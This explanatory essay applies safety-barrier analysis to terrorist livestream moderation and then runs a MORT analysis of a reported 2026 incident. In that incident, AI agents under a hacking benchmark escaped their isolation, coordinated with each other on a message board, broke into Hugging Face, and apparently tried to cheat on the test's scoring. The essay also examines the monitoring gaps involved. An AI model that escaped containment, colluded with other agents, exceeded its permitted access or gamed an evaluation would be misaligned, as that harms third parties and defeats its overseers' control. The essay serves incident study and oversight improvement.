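A few hours into the crisis, Mohan and his colleagues let the software remove flagged videos without waiting for a reviewer. According to The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, Mohan called this a trade-off, because the software also deleted many legitimate videos. News organisations could appeal the removal of their videos.

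In barrier terms, YouTube had removed human review from a series of elements. Reviewers could no longer delay or wrongly reject a removal, but they also couldn't prevent a false alarm. Removing review was also a bypass, with some of the safeguards that plants use. Senior managers approved it, appeals substituted for the reviewers' judgement, and YouTube said it would restore review when the crisis subsided. A plant would also have set a time to reconsider the decision.

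The change could not help with copies the software failed to flag. Mohan said the matching could recognise a video cut in half, but not an animated version or an altered snippet of two or three seconds. YouTube then disabled the search for recent uploads. This made new copies harder to find but didn't remove any, so it is a mitigation barrier.

Another mitigation barrier was software that places reports from established news organisations at the top of search results during a crisis. Mohan said it worked and that basic searches led to reliable sources. The same article in The Independent reports that users could easily find the video for many hours by searching for terms such as "New Zealand". Both accounts may be true if the news reports appeared above copies of the video, but then the barrier was inadequate for anyone who scrolled down.

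YouTube did not publish a figure like Facebook's block rate. The company said it removed tens of thousands of videos, without giving an exact number, and closed hundreds of accounts, according to its statement in The Hill's *YouTube removed ‘tens of thousands’ of videos after New Zealand shooting*.

### Sharing hashes between companies

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded, keeps a shared database of hashes. When one member hashes a new version of a video, the others can look for that version without having to discover it first. Facebook contributed more than 800 distinct videos after Christchurch.

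Hash sharing is a degradation control rather than a barrier. It keeps each company's matching up to date, but an upload stops only if the company's own software finds a match and acts on it. Each company also applies its own rules, so a version of the video banned on one site may be allowed on another.

The database could not cover 8chan or the file-sharing sites where copies remained available. It also contained hashes of files but not of links, so users could post links to copies stored elsewhere. Rosen wrote in March 2019 that GIFCT was experimenting with sharing such links.

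### What the 80% block rate measures

Facebook blocked 1.2 million of 1.5 million copies at upload, or 80%. If an analyst treated this as the matching barrier's performance, its miss rate would be 20% and its risk reduction factor would be 5.

The figure is good evidence that matching removed a great deal of work, because reviewers and users would otherwise have had to find another 1.2 million videos. It also shows that most uploads were similar enough to a known version for software to recognise them.

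The 1.5 million includes only the copies that Facebook found. If it missed another 100,000, the block rate was 75%, and if it missed 500,000, the rate was 60%. Some copies certainly survived. A year later, the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found eight clips of the attack on Facebook, as it reports in *Broken Promises*. Eight is few compared with the 4.5 million items that Facebook had removed by then, but the group was searching from outside and could not sample the whole site.

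The rate is based on uploads, not people or views. Someone who tried and failed to upload the same file ten times would add ten to the number of blocked copies, while one copy that got through might have reached ten people or 100,000. If the 300,000 copies that got through averaged 20 views each, they would have had six million views in total, compared with 4,000 for the original.

A 24-hour average also hides changes during the day. Matching probably performed worse in the first hours, when Facebook had hashed few versions of the video and interest in it was growing. A barrier that blocks 50% in the first hour and 90% by the evening may do less good than its average suggests.

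The 80% figure applies only to the spread of copies. The barriers against the live broadcast had one demand that day and did not stop it. A single success rate for Facebook's AI would make no sense, because the classifier and the matching software did different jobs.

### Which failures had a common cause

The other two failures on the live path caused the reviewers' inaction, so hiring more reviewers, beyond the roughly 15,000 Facebook already had, would not have helped.

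The classifier and the viewers were technically separate detectors. A shortage of training videos affects only the classifier, and the audience's sympathies affect only whether viewers report the stream. But the attacker influenced both, by filming from his own point of view and by advertising the stream on 8chan. It is unclear whether he chose the camera angle to evade the classifier, and he had another obvious reason to want it. An attacker can defeat two detectors that share no fault if he can influence both.

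The classifier missed the livestream because it lacked examples of such a rare event, while the matching software failed to recognise copies of a known video that people had edited. Training a better violence classifier would therefore not have made the hashes more tolerant of edits. The classifier's failure still affected the matching software, because a longer broadcast gave people more to record. This increased the number of demands on the software but not its chance of missing any one copy.

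The strongest link between barrier failures was across companies, because the same edits, such as a watermark or a changed frame size, could defeat matching on both Facebook and YouTube. Someone whose edited version got through on one site had reason to try it on the other. Hash sharing reduces this problem only after a member company has found that version.

At YouTube, failures of the matching software also slowed human review, the second barrier, because each altered copy that the software could not automatically delete joined the reviewers' queue.

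### Judging with hindsight

The missing barrier looks obvious to investigators because they know what happened. Before 15 March, Facebook's engineers had to consider suicides, bomb threats, fights, animal cruelty and many other things people might broadcast, and a classifier for first-person shootings was one of dozens of possible projects.

Tripod's definition of "missing" partly guards against this, because a barrier counts as missing only if good practice at the time called for it. By that standard, it would be unfair to list a broadcast delay as missing, since social media companies did not generally use one. It is less clear whether limits on who could broadcast should be listed. Gizmodo reports that even an account that Facebook had internally flagged as a potential terrorist kept its access to Live, and that people had already broadcast killings on the service. Facebook could have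 seen this gap before the Christchurch attack.

The narrow rule for urgent reports is also easier to criticise than the classifier, because adding violence to a list that already contained suicide needed no new technology or training data. But the rule's narrowness may have had only a small effect. The live broadcast had ended before the first report, so a broader rule would not have shortened it.

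One incident is also very weak evidence of a barrier's usual performance. A classifier that had caught 19 of the last 20 violent streams would look the same in this investigation as one that had caught none. The oil industry paper *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management by Applying Proactive Incident Investigation* suggests investigating individual barrier failures even when no major accident follows. Facebook could have done this each time it discovered a violent stream that its software had missed, and would then have had a record of misses before March 2019.

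### What Facebook changed

By May 2019, Facebook had begun to restrict access to Live for people who had broken certain rules anywhere on the site. Rosen (2019) announced the change in *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research*. Gizmodo describes a 30-day suspension after one serious violation. This restriction could have stopped the Christchurch gunman only if Facebook had already caught him breaking a rule. He posted links to his manifesto seven minutes before the broadcast, which left very little time for anyone to find them and suspend him.

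The company also let users report violence or terrorism with one click. For the classifier, engineers collected police body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational and simulated shootings. According to the internal document, the time needed to detect a livestreamed shooting fell from five minutes to about 12 seconds.

If a classifier had flagged the Christchurch stream 12 seconds after the first shots and software had ended it at once, viewers would have missed nearly all of the violence. If the flag had gone to a reviewer who took two minutes, more than two minutes of violence would still have been broadcast. But a detection time describes only the streams the classifier catches. A performance standard would also need the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, preferably measured on footage unlike the training videos.

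Some violent streams still got past the software in later years. Gizmodo lists the 2020 shooting of retired police captain David Dorn, a shooting a few months later that the victim's boyfriend broadcast, and a 2021 bomb threat that stayed live for hours. A miss rate can't be calculated from these cases either, because nobody outside Facebook knows how many violent streams the software stopped.

### Halle, October 2019

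On 9 October 2019, a gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. He broadcast the attack on Twitch, a video service owned by Amazon. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the stream lasted 35 minutes and had five live viewers. Twitch then automatically published a recording, which about 2,200 people viewed before the company removed it. Twitch said it removed the recording after 30 minutes. Tech Against Terrorism (2019), an organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist content, reported nearly 30 minutes but later amended that report, so the removal time is uncertain.

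The barriers against the live broadcast did no better than in Christchurch. The attack was streamed on Twitch, so it did not test Facebook's new classifier. Twitch's own software made the first copy by automatically recording the stream, and about 440 people watched that recording for each person who had seen the attack live.

Halle was a better test of cooperation between companies. After Christchurch, GIFCT had created a Content Incident Protocol, under which members warn each other and share hashes quickly. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists four conditions for using it: a real attack, a video by the attacker or an accomplice, footage of murder or attempted murder, and distribution on members' platforms or so widely elsewhere that it seems certain to reach them.

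VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response to the Halle terrorist attack?* says that GIFCT activated the protocol immediately. GIFCT's own timeline (GIFCT, 2019) shows a slower response. Members first communicated at about 5.00 am Pacific time, GIFCT learned at about 9.15 that copies of the video were circulating, and its board declared the incident at 10.09, 54 minutes later. Individual companies had started their own searches earlier, but the delay in the response through the shared database left people a long time to make new versions.

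GIFCT members hashed 36 distinct videos after the Halle attack, compared with more than 800 after Christchurch, and GIFCT considered the Halle material much less influential online. The protocol may not have caused the difference, because the Halle stream had only five live viewers and fewer people may have wanted to copy the video. According to a news report preserved in News Sniffer's *Germany shooting*, GIFCT and the companies would not say how many people had seen the footage or how much of it software had removed automatically.

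Copies also spread where the protocol had little effect. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports 53,000 views on the messaging service Telegram. Four days after the attack, somebody uploaded a propaganda video containing a clip from Halle to YouTube, where it stayed for about 16 hours, according to the group's *Clip from Halle Shooter’s Video Included in Neo-Nazi Propaganda Video on YouTube*. The group campaigns for stricter moderation, but the case fits what Mohan had said about short clips. A hash of the whole video may not match a few seconds of it inside another video.

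### Buffalo, May 2022

On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in another attack broadcast live on Twitch. This time, Twitch removed the stream less than two minutes after the violence started, the company confirmed to Axios (*Live streaming motivated the Buffalo shooter*, 2022).

Hadero (2022) compares this with 17 minutes for Facebook in Christchurch. The comparison is slightly unfair to Facebook, since the Christchurch stream showed about 11 minutes of footage after the first shots. But Facebook did not end that stream, which might have run for longer. Either way, Twitch's response was much faster than the response to either earlier attack.

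| Attack | Time live | Live audience | Distinct videos hashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, 2019 | 17 minutes, 11 of them after the first shots | Fewer than 200 views | More than 800 |
| Halle, 2019 | 35 minutes | 5 people | 36 |
| Buffalo, 2022 | Less than 2 minutes after the violence started | About 20 people | About 130 |

An analyst can't credit a classifier based on the removal time, because a viewer or someone else may have alerted Twitch. The removal time does show that a platform's barriers can end the livestream of an attack early.

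The fast removal did not prevent copies from spreading. Kotaku counted roughly 20 viewers from screenshots, and one was enough to make a recording. Links to the video stayed on Facebook for hours. Meta automatically removed about a million items related to the attack from Facebook and Instagram, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general reported by BuzzFeed News. The investigators still found the video 17 times on Reddit, seven times on Instagram and twice on Twitter.

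The links exposed a gap that was already visible in 2019, when Facebook described experiments with sharing web addresses. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) acknowledges that its database did not yet include hashes of web addresses during the Buffalo attack, although GIFCT had announced them the year before. Users could therefore post a link to a site outside GIFCT without uploading anything for the members' software to match.

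GIFCT warns that the number of distinct videos does not show how often people viewed or shared them. The number is therefore a poor measure of how well the barriers worked. More versions could mean that uploaders tried harder or that members searched more thoroughly. Members also found about 740 distinct images from Buffalo. Video counts have varied a great deal since that attack. GIFCT (2022) counted about 49 distinct videos after an attack in Memphis in September 2022, and GIFCT (2023) counted one after an attack in Louisville in April 2023.

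### Attacks since 2025

GIFCT replaced its protocol in September 2025, and its highest response to footage like the Christchurch video is now a Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists eight of these between December 2025 and September 2026, three of them within eight days in September 2026. GIFCT activated the old protocol nine times between October 2019 and May 2025. The new category also covers some material that GIFCT used to classify separately, which may explain part of the increase, but the shared database still seems to be needed more often.

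One of the eight was an attack on a mosque in San Diego on 18 May 2026, in which two teenagers killed three people and then died. They filmed it during a video call on the encrypted messaging service Signal. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* reports that the person on the other end pointed a camera at the call so that somebody on the chat service Discord could watch. That viewer recorded it, and copies later appeared on websites that collect violent footage. *San Diego mosque attackers shared video of shooting, writings citing racist ideology* (Ash, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers expressed admiration for earlier mass shooters, and CBS News adds that they seem to have called themselves "sons" of the Christchurch gunman.

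Facebook's improved classifier, one-click reports and restrictions on Live were not on this path. Signal cannot read the content of its users' calls, so it had no video classifier. Only the people watching could have detected the attack from the call. One of them twice urged another to have somebody call the police, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The person on the Signal call had been connected for about 20 minutes before the shooting began, which was longer than the Christchurch broadcast.

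## Management oversight and risk trees applied to AI developers

An investigator who starts from a failed barrier, as in the analysis of the Christchurch livestream, has to work back to the managers. The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), a chart of what an ideal safety programme would contain, already includes them. The investigator compares a company with the chart item by item.

William Johnson developed MORT for the US Atomic Energy Commission around 1970, after retiring as general manager of the National Safety Council. Investigators had long attributed accidents to unsafe acts and conditions in the workplace. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), MORT shifted the focus to conditions that management controls.

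*MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992) describes Johnson's five-level ranking of safety programmes, from companies that fall short of the law to an ideal that nobody had yet built. Johnson thought each step up might cut the yearly rate of disastrous accidents tenfold, though this was a target for MORT rather than a measured result.

Johnson's main text is 450 pages long, and the chart is its index. According to the NRI Foundation, which grew out of the Noordwijk Risk Initiative and publishes a newer manual, the first manual condensed the text into 42 pages of questions. That manual was meant to accompany the text, but people now use the chart and questions without the text.

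### Going down the tree

The tree has a loss at the top, such as an injury or damage to equipment, and two branches below it, one for assumed risks and the other for oversights and omissions.

An assumed risk is a specific risk that somebody identified and analysed, and that a manager with the right authority then accepted. Any other cause of the loss counts as an oversight or omission. A company therefore can't decide after an accident that it had accepted a risk nobody considered.

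Suppose a manager knows that the overfill trip on a gasoline tank fails on one demand in a hundred, and accepts that risk for a year while the company buys a second trip. If the trip fails at random during that year and the tank overflows, the loss belongs under assumed risks, but if the tank overflows because a technician set the switch wrongly, it belongs under oversights and omissions.

That branch divides again into specific controls and management systems. Specific controls cover what happened, including the hazard, the barriers, the supervision of the work and the emergency response. Management systems cover why it happened, including the company's policies, how it carried them out and how it assessed risks. The wrongly set switch falls under specific controls, while the lack of a rule requiring someone to test the switch after maintenance falls under management systems.

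Knox and Eicher count over 1,500 basic items at the bottom of the tree. The analyst judges each one adequate or "less than adequate" (LTA). By convention, analysts colour adequate items green, LTA items red and items that need more information blue.

For each barrier, the analyst asks four questions:

- Was a barrier possible?
- Did the company provide one?
- Did people use it?
- Did it work?

The right repair depends on the answer. In the Tempe crash, for example, Volvo had provided automatic braking but Uber's test car did not use it, so a better automatic braking system would not have helped.

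### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

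OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, released a separate investigation the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

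It is unclear whether anyone has published a MORT analysis of an AI developer. Neither of these reports is a MORT analysis, so the verdicts below are a new application of the tree. They cover only a few of its items.

The evidence about OpenAI's management is also rather one-sided. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official start date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Most of what is known about earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, whose admissions are probably more reliable than its reassurances.

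### Were the barriers provided, used and working?

All the barriers in this table were possible, so it starts with the second question.

| Barrier or element | Provided? | Used? | Worked? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Yes | Yes | No | LTA |
| Separation of agents from each other | Partly; they shared a service | Yes | No | LTA |
| Instructions to solve the task only as intended | Yes | Yes | No | LTA |
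| Monitors that check the agents' reasoning | For other work | No | Not tested | LTA |
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity | In public products | No, on purpose | Not tested | Not known |

The instructions were a symbolic barrier. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

An industrial plant would treat switching off the classifiers as a bypass, which requires a permit and a substitute measure. OpenAI used isolation as the main substitute but has not published a record of who approved the arrangement or on what conditions. Without that record, it is hard to judge whether the arrangement was adequate.

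The reasoning monitors are easier to judge because OpenAI already ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the monitors did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the earlier monitors would have performed, since OpenAI improved their ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. But even a less sensitive monitor might have caught something, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

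### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
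| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal server | They took the server offline that day, then rebuilt it with tighter controls |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was in service | OpenAI approved a restart |
| 19 July | Another security alert led back to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. At least eight days later, during the response to the early July outage, neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, according to OpenAI. This seems a more serious management failure than a missed alarm, because OpenAI had the information and needed no new technology to pass it on.

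The response on 5 and 6 July was better. OpenAI shut down the server, blocked the flaw it had found and reported it to the software's developer. But the repair addressed the server but not the agents' tendency to attack it. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21.00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents back on the internet about three hours later, at 00.06. The timeline lists no further alert until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

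In the technical report, OpenAI says that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter summary it says they "should have", which, unlike "could", is an admission that the company fell short of a standard.

### Verdicts on oversight

| Branch | Verdict | Published facts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before the first tests | Not known | OpenAI has not published one |
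| Risk assessment before the restart | LTA | Leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board |
| Isolation requirements | LTA | The rules let agents share a service that had outside access |
| Monitoring | LTA | Reasoning monitors did not cover these evaluations |
| Passing warnings to managers | LTA | What responders learned on 27 June did not reach the leaders |
| Response on 27 June | LTA | The run continued after the agents had broken the conditions of the test |
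| Server repair on 5 and 6 July | Adequate for the known flaw | OpenAI blocked it within about a day |
| Authority to stop a run | Not known | OpenAI has not said who could have stopped the run in June |
| Review by safety committees | Not known | OpenAI says they reviewed the repairs, but not whether they reviewed the restart |
| Warning Hugging Face | Adequate | OpenAI contacted it on the day it found the connection |
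| Shutting down the model | LTA | One version ran until 29 July, nine days after that |

A good risk assessment would probably have covered tasks that agents could not solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An assessor could have asked what a very persistent agent would do given days to work on an impossible task, even without foreseeing the break-in.

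Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The article interprets OpenAI's own report, so it adds little independent evidence.

### OpenAI's corrective measures

OpenAI has since restricted internet access from its research systems and requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. Reasoning monitors must now cover all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

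It has also changed the rule for stopping a run. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop, so the new rule is an improvement when nobody yet understands what the agents are doing.

The rule may still be too slow for some incidents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause could take an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first obtaining internal data from its servers. Preventing this would have required an alert based on earlier activity. OpenAI is working on software that stops a run automatically if nobody answers.

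To improve management, OpenAI plans to set written triggers for escalating a warning and clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart. It also wants to train its models to report broken tasks or stop safely instead of looking for ways around them.

These measures address most of the LTA branches, but OpenAI was still developing several of them in August. A MORT analyst would mark those as not known until there was evidence that they worked. OpenAI could gather such evidence by, for example, running an unannounced drill in which a researcher reports a suspicious message between agents, and measuring how long the report takes to reach somebody who can stop the run.

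### Is the tree too long?

Working through 1,500 items at two minutes each would take 50 hours, not counting time to gather evidence. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Management Oversight and Risk Tree* calls the chart "large and rather complex", and Knox and Eicher admit that newcomers may find it overwhelming.

The questions can also be hard to understand. The *NRI MORT User's Manual* (Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues, 2009) describes a project with the Royal Dutch Navy to translate the manual into Dutch. The translators spent so much effort clarifying the English questions that the project became a two-year revision of the manual and the tree.

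Analysts can use a shorter chart called Mini-MORT, which *Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) Analysis* describes as a checklist of which barriers and controls were less than adequate and which management failings explain them. They can also skip branches that plainly do not apply, such as medical treatment in the Hugging Face case. The full chart is most useful for finding omissions, because an investigator working from memory may never ask whether a safety committee reviewed the restart.

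### Hindsight and the missing standard

It is easy to judge a response "less than adequate" once the damage is known. The on-call staff on 27 June saw an alert from a test of hacking ability, in which suspicious activity was normal, and they could not know what would happen two weeks later.

An analyst can partly correct for hindsight by using only what people knew at the time. The responders had already established that agents were communicating through a system meant for something else and using it to reach other parts of the network. This broke the isolation that the test depended on, whether or not anyone later attacked Hugging Face. The team that saw a single agent misbehave in May is harder to fault, because OpenAI has published so little about what the team knew or whom it told.

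Companies can also use MORT before an accident. Knox and Eicher recommend it for evaluating existing safety programmes as well as investigating accidents. They define an incident as a barrier or control failure without consequences, which fits the events of May and June reasonably well. An analysis at the end of June would have relied much less on hindsight, and OpenAI could still have acted on it.

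The lack of an agreed standard is a more serious problem. Johnson and his colleagues built their ideal programme from the best practice of established industries, but AI developers have no comparable body of practice. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that the firm's experts still see open questions about which standards, controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

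An analyst can instead hold a company to its own rules. OpenAI, for example, required isolation and already used reasoning monitors elsewhere. Some standards also apply to almost any organisation, such as the expectation that a warning reaches the people who decide whether to continue. Most of the LTA verdicts above rely on one of these two kinds of standard. Neither kind establishes how many agents a company can safely run at once, or for how many days. A verdict on those questions would mostly be the analyst's opinion, so "not known" is the more accurate entry.

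### Who accepted the risk?

Nothing OpenAI has published shows that a manager knowingly accepted the risk of agents breaking into another company. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. This is a general policy, but an assumed risk has to be specific. The loss therefore belongs under oversights and omissions, unless OpenAI has an unreleased record of such a decision.

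A record for the restart on 7 July might have looked like this invented one:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | Agents may reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| Reason for accepting it | The company needs the test results, and engineers have blocked the known flaw |
| Conditions | Stop the run if agents contact each other or any outside address |
| Accepted by | A named research director |
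| Expires | 14 July |

To set the conditions, the director would have had to ask whether agents had already done either of these things. The responders from 27 June could have told the director about the message board. The conditions would also have required monitoring that could detect a breach. Agents broke both conditions on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

Without such a record, the decision tends to fall to whoever is on duty. When the on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run could continue, they may in effect have accepted a risk on behalf of the company. Knox and Eicher say that an ideal programme refers remaining risks to "proper management levels". This protects junior staff, who might otherwise be blamed for a decision that was not theirs to make.

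A record also helps an investigator tell whether the director considered the risk and wrongly thought it was tiny, or whether nobody considered it. In the first case, OpenAI would need to improve how it estimates risk, and in the second, it would need to change who reviews a restart and what they have to be told.

Signing the form could easily become routine, especially if the manager who signs it also needs the test results. A vague entry such as "cyber tests carry some risk" would be worse than none, because the company could use it to excuse almost any outcome. A manager also cannot accept every risk. An OpenAI director can reasonably accept a risk to OpenAI's own servers, but not a risk to Hugging Face, which had no say in the tests and did not know they were taking place.
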